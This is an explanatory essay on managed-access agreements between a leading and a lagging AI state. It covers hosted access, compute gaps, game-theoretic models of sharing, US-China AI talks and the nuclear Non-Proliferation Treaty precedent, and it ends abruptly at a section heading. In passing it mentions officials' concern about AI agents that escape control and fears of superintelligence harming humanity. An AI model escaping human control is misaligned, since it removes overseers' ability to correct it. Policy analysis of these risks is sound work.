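# Managed-access agreements: giving a lagging state controlled access to advanced AI

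## What a managed-access agreement is

A managed-access agreement is a bargain in which one state lets another use some of its AI, within limits and under supervision, in return for commitments. The first state, the leader, is home to the companies or laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. The second, the laggard, has no system of that class, and it needs the leader's systems, fears them, or both. Its commitments might include a promise not to build such systems itself.

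So far this is mostly an idea. No complete agreement of this kind between AI rivals has come to light. What exists is a handful of proposals, some partial practice by companies and governments, and a longer record of bargains over other technologies, nuclear power above all. (Chemical-weapons inspectors use the words "managed access" too, for something different.)

### Models, weights and compute

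An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous tasks. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and nobody can take a copy back. Developers publish the weights of "open-weight" models and keep those of closed models secret. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months.

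Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. The cost of running a model grows with its use, so it is spread across countries roughly as the users are. Training takes a very large amount of compute in one concentrated effort, and its cost does not depend on how many people later use the model. A middling state can therefore often afford to use a frontier model that it could not afford to train.

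With hosted access, the model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and the user sends requests and receives answers over a network. The provider can read the requests, refuse some of them, limit their number or stop the service. This control makes the access "managed", and a leader that handed over the weights would permanently lose that control.

### Grant, promise and security

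The agreement has three parts: what the leader grants, what the laggard promises in return, and what secures the exchange. Suppose the leader hosts a frontier model for the laggard's hospitals, universities and power-grid engineers. In return, the laggard promises not to train any model of its own with more than a stated amount of compute, and to open its large data centres to inspection. If inspectors find a forbidden training run, the leader cuts back the service. If the leader cuts the service without such a finding, the compute limit no longer binds the laggard.

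In a managed-access agreement, a leading state gives named users in a lagging state hosted access to advanced AI, and the lagging state promises to limit its own AI development. Inspection and each side's right to stop performing secure the agreement. Security is the hard part because the two sides run different risks. The leader can switch off access in an afternoon, but a laggard that has held back its own AI programme for five years cannot recover that time. The definition therefore needs to include security as well as the exchange of access for limits, since security is the part most likely to decide whether anybody signs.

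### Arrangements that look similar

Under an ordinary commercial subscription, a state gets access to AI for a fee but promises nothing about its own AI. A ministry in Delhi or Madrid that pays for an American model must follow the company's terms of use, but its government remains free to build whatever it can. The customer also has little assurance of continued access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo urging middle-sized states to build frontier AI jointly, points out that the provider of a closed model can restrict, degrade or end the service. Even open-weight models can carry licence terms. Meta's Llama licence, for example, excludes most military applications.

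An export licence is issued by one government acting alone, and the importing state is not a party to it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries. The US government can attach conditions to these licences and can rewrite the rule a month later. If an importing state had first negotiated a development limit in return for a steady supply of licences, the licences would be a way of carrying out a managed-access agreement, though the paperwork might look much the same.

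Development aid is harder to separate from managed access. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that a rich AI state could share: the resources for developing AI (compute, data, training for specialists), access to finished systems, and money earned from AI. Sharing any of these to promote growth in poorer countries is aid, because the donor asks for no limit in return. But they also list a strategic motive, where the donor makes access conditional on the recipient adopting common governance rules. Calling this a full managed-access agreement would be a stretch, since the recipient remains free to develop what it likes within those rules, but it is clearly similar because the donor grants access in exchange for a promise.

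Allies, finally, share technology because they already have a relationship, usually based on common defence or a common adversary. A loose current example is Pax Silica, an American attempt to build a US-led bloc for AI and chip supply chains. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries signed its "Declaration on AI Opportunity". An alliance gives its members much of the assurance of compliance that an agreement between rivals would have to create from scratch, through inspection and penalties.

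### A company with vetted foreign users

A company that offers its model to vetted foreign agencies without a treaty is harder to classify. Two existing programs come close to this. Anthropic, an American AI company, runs Project Glasswing, which lets selected defenders use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Its competitor OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Each company sets its own access tiers, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, finds no shared standard for who gets access or on what terms. Some security researchers complain that they do not know what kind of access they have received.

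Suppose such a scheme admits a foreign government's cyber-defence agency. The agency gets real access, and the company fully manages that access by choosing the users, monitoring their use and keeping the ability to end it. In return, the agency promises only to use the model responsibly, and its government gives up nothing. The agency has almost no assurance that its access will last, because the company cannot bind its own government. Anthropic's foreign users learned this in June 2026, when a US directive led the company to suspend two of its models.

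This scheme therefore provides managed access without a managed-access agreement. If the two governments exchanged letters that tied the agency's admission to a commitment by its state, the same scheme and software could serve as the grant in such an agreement. The company schemes are thus useful evidence about how to run the access, but they provide little evidence about whether states would keep their commitments.

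### Rivals and partners

The bargain depends heavily on which lagging state the leader is dealing with. China is a close rival whose companies build capable general-purpose models, and it is developing its own chips. One could dispute calling it a laggard, since the label fits only in the sense that the most capable systems are currently American. A Chinese limit on development would be valuable to the leader because it would restrain a programme that might otherwise catch up. But being so close also makes the limit unattractive to China, and it makes the leader wary of granting access, since a rival can learn a good deal from the outputs of a model it uses.

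Most of Europe, India and the Gulf states are partners without a frontier developer. France's Mistral is a partial exception, since Abecassis and colleagues rate its models below the frontier but comparable to it. A promise by Portugal not to train a frontier model would require no sacrifice and be worth almost nothing to Washington. A leader can instead want a partner's business, a place in its supply chain, common safety rules and care to keep the technology from leaking to the rival.

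The partner's main worry is the terms of its dependence. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A state that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, worse terms of trade and loss of access, while one that holds back may fall behind in its economy and defence. They propose a joint programme because most states cannot afford the cost alone. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading compute cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

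Partner governments have not settled whether to refrain from building their own advanced AI. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, has called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". His criticism comes fairly close to asking partners not to build, though he was making a public argument and offered no guarantee in exchange.

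The two relationships also affect each other because China supplies AI to the partners. Its open-weight models are cheap and sometimes come with free or low-cost infrastructure, so a state that can download one has less reason to accept strict conditions on an American model.

### How wide the gap is

For compute, Abecassis and colleagues use data from the research organisation Epoch AI. They put the American share of world AI compute in 2025 at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Their figures for October 2025 are in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

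| Where | AI compute, October 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| The other six G7 members together | 79,000 |

On this count, the United States had between four and five times as much as China and almost fourteen times as much as the other six G7 members combined. The data track AI supercomputers by country, so the numbers are best used to compare countries, not to count every chip. They may also understate what Chinese developers can use, because some rent chips abroad, a practice the Commerce Department targeted in November 2026.

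The lag between models is much less certain. The same memo gives two figures for open-weight models, which include many of the leading Chinese systems. Some nearly matched closed frontier models in certain capabilities after about three months, while released open models overall trailed by more than six. Both figures date from 2025, and developers on both sides have replaced their models since. In mid-2026 RUSI judged that the gap had narrowed sharply, with some open models near the frontier on tests of cyber skills, although closed models kept an edge in the most difficult work of exploiting software flaws. It also warned that the widely cited lag "of months" rests on contested data. In September 2026 President Trump claimed a much larger American lead of one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but with no stated measure behind it.

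This range matters for the bargain. A development limit would require China to stop just short of parity if the lag is three months. If the lag is two years, the leader has much less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to make concessions in exchange for a limit.

### The US-China dialogue

The nearest thing to a forum where such a bargain could come up is the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The two governments agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported. Officials held a first session in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping put the dialogue on a formal footing in Washington. The White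 House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives its purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and adds a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. (The fact sheet speaks of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.)

The published agenda for the US-China AI talks does not include an exchange of access for limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined the American side of the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also mentioned AI agents that escape control,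 and cyber and biological weapons capabilities that reach non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contains no commitment to slow development. The alert channel is also unfinished. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff it or which incidents would count.

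Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would limit the use of AI but not its development, and neither side gave access in exchange. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. By the end of November, no separate round of the dialogue that month had been reported.

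American policy on access has been moving the other way. CBS News reported that when Trump was asked in September about opening up American AI to China, he rejected the idea on the ground that a country in the lead does not do that. The new chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years if they were no longer the most advanced by then. He did not mention any promise from China.

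## Why a leader would share and a laggard would accept

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what a state would have to give up for access to advanced AI, but several researchers have. Their proposals differ in what the leader would share, and differ much more in what the laggard would give up.

### What the proposals offer and ask

O'Keefe (2024) makes the lightest demands. In *Chips for Peace*, he proposes a club built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips away from states that refuse the rules. The benefits could be subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved capacity for running them, training, or cash. O'Keefe treats these benefits as compensation for the burden of regulation. A recipient could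 keep developing its own AI if it met the common safety standards. He warns that a badly designed benefit could reward betrayal, because a state might leave the club and keep the chips or weights it had received. Hosted access avoids that problem because the state never holds the chips or weights.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to hardware instead. He models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and gained a claim to civilian nuclear technology. A state could import the best AI chips in large numbers only if an international agency had found that its rules for frontier AI met agreed safeguards. This gives a state more than access to a hosted model would, because a state with enough chips can train models as well as run them. Belfield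 worries little about betrayal because chips age fast. A supplier need not recall old chips, since a state that stops receiving new generations soon falls behind. He expects resentment from large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and hostility from China. He replies that export controls had already cut China off from advanced chips by 2024, so an agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

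The strictest draft agreement would ban large training runs by the leader as well as the laggard. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition against building AI far more capable than humans, which they fear could wipe out humanity. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) and supervise runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so members could no longer train a model on that scale.

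In return, states that join would get security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. MIRI, the American research institute where Scher works, adds in a separate post that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. A member that wanted to leave would first spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and it could still face sanctions or sabotage if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. In exchange, the United States would get protection from a danger that all countries share, so a government that doubts the danger has little reason to sign.

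Other drafts would set a different threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found suggested thresholds for international control ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A laggard could train another DeepSeek-R1 without permission under the highest threshold, but under the lowest, controls would begin at about one four-thousandth of that model's training compute. A development limit can therefore restrict almost none of a laggard's AI industry or a large part of it, and the same hosted model might be generous compensation for the looser limit but poor compensation for the stricter one.

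Some writers on benefit sharing first consider what to grant and only later how to limit it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the US government could share money earned from advanced AI, or monitored access to private cutting-edge models, to win other states' agreement on how AI is governed.

A laggard may still refuse. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues raise the possibility that sharing is redundant because the market may spread AI widely and quickly anyway. They also warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* similarly warns that if the United States uses sharing to reinforce its dominance, poorer countries may end up with little autonomy or leverage.

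In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Taken at face value, this public position conflicts with a managed-access agreement, because a state that promised not to build advanced AI in exchange for access would give up a right that Beijing says every country should keep.

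These are diplomatic statements, aimed partly at American export controls, so they are weak evidence of what China would accept in private. They also don't oblige Chinese companies to share their strongest systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to keep their best models proprietary. Even so, O'Keefe thinks his package may have to compete with Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions.

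### A model of the bargain

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when a leader and a laggard would both keep to a sharing agreement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the proposed agreement, the leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the laggard stops its own research. No higher authority can punish a state that breaks the agreement, so each side must have its own reasons to comply. The paper is listed on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research page, but the full text is a July 2022 draft marked as preliminary. No later version has turned up, so its numbers are best treated as illustrative.

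The game has two states and no fixed end. Each state holds a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts ahead by a gap of G units. Every period runs as follows:

1. Each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. All other payoffs are measured against this cost.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. With probability φ it causes a failure, such as an accident or a misuse of its new technology, and each failure costs both states λ.
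3. A new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be the one that yields transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. Nobody knows in advance where this threshold lies. Each step beyond the frontier crosses it with probability θ, and then the players have no more moves.
4. If the threshold is still ahead, the state with more knowledge chooses how much to give the other. Knowledge received this way carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it out.

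Each period, a unit of knowledge earns the leader α if only the leader holds it, or earns each state α/2 if both hold it. After one state first reaches transformative AI, in every later period it gains τ and the other state loses κ. Both states discount future payoffs by a factor of δ per period.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the new unit and passes on one older unit, so the gap stays at G. The leader does not share the final discovery, which brings transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and passes nothing on, both permanently go back to acting without a pact.

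The leader is certain to finish first and avoids the failures that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, but it gives up any chance of winning the larger prize.

### When the gap is too small or too large

Stafford and Trager find that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is hopelessly behind, but only if α, the everyday benefit of ordinary AI advances, is low enough. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it can work in two ways. If everyday advances are worth little, a distant laggard stops research on its own and the leader shares nothing. If they are worth somewhat more and failures are very harmful, the distant laggard would continue its research, but the leader shares knowledge in exchange for the laggard stopping, only to avoid its accidents.

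When everyday benefits are higher, a large gap no longer prevents a race. The laggard does research however far behind it is, because each advance is useful in itself, and a leader with a comfortable lead sees no reason to share. The pact can then survive only if the gap is moderate, with the laggard close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to prefer a deal. This Goldilocks effect requires fairly frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them brings transformative AI, and high stakes in the final race. If everyday benefits rise further, the pact cannot survive at any gap.

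Stafford and Trager illustrate the effect with one set of values. The chance of a discovery, ν, is 0.4 per period, so a research programme makes one every two and a half periods on average. The chance θ that a discovery brings transformative AI is 0.1, so if only the leader does research, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. Each state that does research causes failures from which both sides lose an expected 0.25 per period (λφ). With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 19 today, so with α at 0.9, each new unit of knowledge is worth 17.1 to a leader that keeps it private. Passing on an old unit lowers the leader's payoff by 8.55 and raises the laggard's by the same amount. The winner gains 1 per period (τ) and the loser loses 4 (κ), so finishing first is worth 19 and finishing second means a loss of 76.

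Their draft reports which side breaks the pact at each gap. Solving the game with the same parameters gives the values behind that result (they leave out the knowledge each side already has, and they take the leader's choice just after it has made a discovery):

| Gap | Laggard keeps the pact | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard defects |
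| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader defects |

At a gap of 1, the laggard turns down the deal because a single lucky discovery would let it catch up, and that chance is worth more to it than the free knowledge. At a gap of 2, both sides prefer the deal. The leader does so only narrowly, because the 8.55 it could save by withholding is slightly less than what it would lose in a race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

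The laggard's value under the pact is negative even at the gap where it cooperates. The knowledge it receives roughly offsets the loss from being certain to finish second, but it also suffers from failures in the leader's research, which make the total negative. It accepts because racing would be worse. This outcome falls short of the shared prosperity that advocates of benefit sharing describe.

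When Stafford and Trager lower the cost of losing in their model from 4 to 1, the laggard becomes willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader will not share at any gap because it no longer fears a race. Their model assumes that this cost, κ, is the same for both sides. If it falls to 1 for the laggard but stays at 4 for the leader, the same equations support a pact at gaps of both 1 and 2. This is an inference from the model, not one of their results. It suggests that a leader could make a deal possible at more gaps by promising restraint if the laggard loses, provided the laggard has reason to believe the promise.

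*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a later model without sharing, which helps show what sharing adds. Two evenly matched states choose at the same moment whether to speed up at the expense of safety, and they tend to race when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. Neither state has a lead to protect or knowledge to trade, so cooperation depends mainly on how they weigh those benefits against the risks. The model does give the second state a payoff from adopting the technology later. Managed access could raise that payoff, though the paper does not model it.

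### Why knowledge can succeed where money fails

Paying the laggard to stay out can fail, though it looks simpler than teaching it. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Stafford and Trager therefore test regular payments, but these can also fail because the gap keeps growing while the laggard makes no progress.

Suppose a leader pays a laggard not to race, and a laggard ten units behind would give up racing anyway. Once the leader is ten units ahead, it can stop paying without consequences. The laggard foresees this and would resume research when it is nine units behind, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying at eight. The same reasoning carries back to the first payment, so the two never make a deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap stays constant. The laggard remains as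 able to race in year twenty as in year one, so the leader has the same reason to keep its word.

In some cases only payments work. Slow discovery helps payments work, because the time when the leader could safely stop paying is then too distant to worry the laggard. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

Hosted access, the usual grant in a managed-access agreement, resembles the payments more than the sharing. Stafford and Trager do not solve this case, but when discussing payments they mention that the leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use the technology without learning how it works. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from their model. After five years of using a hosted model, a laggard may have better hospitals and a stronger power grid, but its own stock of knowledge will not have grown,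 while the leader's will have. In the worked example, one further discovery would widen the real gap from 2 to 3, where the leader already prefers to stop sharing. If the leader then cuts off access, the laggard loses all the benefits at once, whereas under the modelled pact it would keep everything it had learned.

This comparison is somewhat too harsh, because users learn things from a hosted model. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research and train on the outputs (distillation). But a leader that manages access well will try to prevent this kind of learning, and the more it succeeds, the more its grant resembles cash.

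A laggard could ask for something that would preserve its threat. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Hosted use of the newest model would benefit the laggard immediately, and a delayed release of older methods would give it a position from which to restart. The leader would have to accept the security risk of releasing those methods, which hosting was meant to avoid.

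### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

So far, each state has known everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two variants. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot make much use of its discoveries without giving itself away, and a failure during secret research exposes it and ends the pact. For some parameter values, the laggard gains from cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But the laggard already receives the leader's knowledge under the pact, so secret research adds only a chance at transformative AI. If transformative AI is many periods away, or failures are likely or severe, the laggard does better not to cheat.

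In the second variant, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the two agree that the leader will share one unit every K periods. Because discoveries arrive at random, the gap between them changes unpredictably. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share on the due date. The laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating, so the deal can collapse even when the leader is honest. It can still hold if the probability and value of each discovery lie in a middle range and any single discovery is unlikely to produce transformative AI.

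In each variant, only one state has incomplete information, whereas real rivals would both have it. Newer work also suggests that a leader may gain more from concealment than Stafford and Trager allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a race model in which an AI developer's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to bring profits and risks, only after a delay. Stafford and Trager play down hidden progress because a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not selling it. That argument was more convincing in 2022. Anthropic now describes developers increasingly using AI to speed up the training of new models, and such a developer benefits from a model even if it never releases it.

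More openness is not always safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a formal model in which states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. An inspection that revealed a smaller gap than expected might therefore weaken the agreement it was meant to protect.

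### How far the model fits real AI

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker. Stafford and Trager allow for private research as long as one state has better access to the results than the other, for instance through export controls. This covers only part of the American case, because American companies make their own decisions about customers and releases. A laggard can also turn to a third supplier, but the model has only two players, so nobody else in it can undercut the leader's offer or catch up while the laggard keeps its promise.

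In the model, knowledge is a single sequence of discoveries, each building on the one before. A leader therefore knows exactly what it is giving and can always choose a number of units that won't improve the laggard's relative position. Real AI progress combines algorithms, data, chips and engineering skill, and a laggard may be weak in one and strong in another. An old training method might do little for a state without chips and a great deal for a state with plenty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a leading state may refuse even cooperation on safety if it would help a rival improve its relative position.

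It is also unclear which row of the table describes the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead and predicts that each state's incentives will depend sensitively on the gap, but seven months could correspond to any of the table's three gaps. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse: the difference in capability, how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and how many months the leader could pause and still be ahead. If progress speeds up, a seven-month lag will represent a larger difference in capability, so a pact could stop being workable even if the lag stays at seven months.

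*Agreements Have a Clock* also models knowledge leakage, in which methods spread from the leader to the laggard and close a fraction of the gap each month. Leakage reduces what the leader has to offer, since the laggard will get part of it without an agreement. But it also slows the decline of a laggard that relies on hosted access, which preserves some of its ability to resume racing. Neither model establishes whether leakage helps or hurts the bargain overall, which probably depends on how fast it is.

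The model makes the pact look better than it should by assuming that a laggard can do no research for 20 periods and then resume with the same chance of discovery as before. In reality, researchers change jobs or emigrate, and equipment gets old. To keep its threat credible, the laggard would need a reserve of trained people and usable chips, which the leader might well mistake for preparations to cheat. Stafford and Trager note that in practice an agreement could permit research in related areas, provided it did not bring the laggard too close to the forbidden technology.

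### The case for widening the lead instead

Anthropic argues that the United States should extend its lead over China. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI to other countries. It says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. Its confidence is based largely on hardware. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

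The argument is partly that a large lead would make AI development safer. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but believes they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large, because the lead brings influence. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit commercially from much of what it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but does not refute it.

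Scher and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about the direction AI should take, but one of their estimates supports Anthropic's case. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A two-year lead would allow a much longer pause for safety work, without any promise from Beijing.

In the Stafford-Trager model, which predates the Anthropic paper by four years, a leader makes concessions because it fears being overtaken, and it offers less for a promise as its lead grows. This suggests that a lead can increase American influence while removing the American motive to bargain. The Anthropic paper seems to fit this pattern. It predicts that a lead will give Washington leverage over Beijing, but it proposes restricting China's access to chips and models and names nothing that China would receive for accepting a limit.

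In the model, China drops out only when everyday advances are worth little. Supporters of a wide lead could argue that no bargain would be necessary in that case, but Anthropic expects such advances to be worth a lot, with AI transforming the economy, science and military power. A state that shared this expectation would keep building even from two years behind, and would have strong reason to make its own chips. Anthropic sees little evidence that the Chinese chip effort will succeed. O'Keefe leaves the outcome open, but thinks success would seriously weaken any chip-based agreement that excluded China.

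The bargain also depends on when transformative AI arrives. The Goldilocks conditions require each discovery to have only a small chance of being the decisive one, so that both sides can expect a long future of cooperation. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, a laggard can expect only a few years of benefits and a leader has little to lose by breaking its word, so the pact might not hold even at a gap that would otherwise suit both sides.

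## The nuclear precedent: civilian technology in return for renouncing weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest precedent for a managed-access agreement. It offers states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Political scientists still disagree about how well it has worked.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

Reactors and bombs both need fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched until the useful isotope makes up a few percent of it. A bomb needs about 90 percent, and an enrichment plant that can make reactor fuel can make bomb material with little extra difficulty. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A state with neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing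 plant can run reactors on imported fuel for decades and have no easy way to get bomb material out of them.

A 1946 report to the US government, quoted in Miller (2017), *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy depend on the same industry and technology. The United States at first kept its nuclear knowledge secret. In December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, under which Washington would share reactors, fuel and training with states that promised not to use them for military purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, uses inspections and material accounts, known as safeguards, to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Washington also hoped to gain influence, and a 1957 American policy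 paper argued that leading in civilian nuclear exports would make other states more willing to accept safeguards.

A recipient under Atoms for Peace promised only not to misuse what it received. It could still build a bomb from its own materials in a separate plant. The NPT, which governments began signing in July 1968, extended the promise to all of a state's nuclear activities.

### What each side promised

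The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other member joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons promises not to make them, acquire them or seek help in making them. Under Article III, it also accepts safeguards on all fissile material in its peaceful nuclear activities. The five weapon states have no such duty. Every supplier promises not to export fissile material, or specialised equipment for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

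In return for a state's promise not to build nuclear weapons, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided it keeps that promise. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help are to cooperate in developing civilian nuclear energy, especially in states without weapons. But the article sets no quantity, price or delivery date, so it doesn't entitle any member to a particular reactor.

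Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to a concession by the nuclear-armed states on their own weapons. It commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no inspector checks progress. States without nuclear weapons therefore made a precise promise that took effect at once, in return for disarmament without a set date and an unspecified amount of help with civilian nuclear technology.

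The treaty also contains a provision similar to hosted access. In the 1960s, some engineers expected to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Article V promised states without weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price that excluded research costs. Because Article I forbids weapon states from handing over a nuclear device or control of one, the supplier would have had to keep control of the explosive and provide only its effects. The idea lost its appeal and no such service ever began, so it provides no evidence about whether states would have accepted using the explosives without possessing them.

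A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it keeps whatever its scientists have learned.

### Did access buy the renunciation?

The IAEA does support peaceful nuclear energy, but it is harder to show that this support changed any state's decision about weapons. Writers on AI governance often treat the nuclear bargain as evidence that sharing benefits attracts members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists the IAEA's support among the ways security agreements encourage states to join, and suggests that an AI agreement could likewise share safe applications.

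Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, finds that states that had made a legal commitment against nuclear weapons were less likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, while states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive it. The opposite would be expected if suppliers had provided access in return for renunciation. Suppliers mostly used nuclear trade to strengthen alliances and to support the enemies of their enemies.

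The rules also allowed this. Article III lets suppliers sell to a state outside the treaty as long as the exported material is under safeguards, even if the buyer has other, uninspected plants. The United States stopped such sales in 1978, when it made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which the main exporting states agree on common rules, did not adopt this condition until 1992. So for about two decades after the treaty took effect, a state could stay outside it and still buy reactors.

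Some governments may still have needed Article IV to justify the treaty at home. But many signatories already had a nuclear-armed ally or no serious interest in a bomb. For them, access to civilian nuclear technology looks more like something that made signing easier than a condition for it.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

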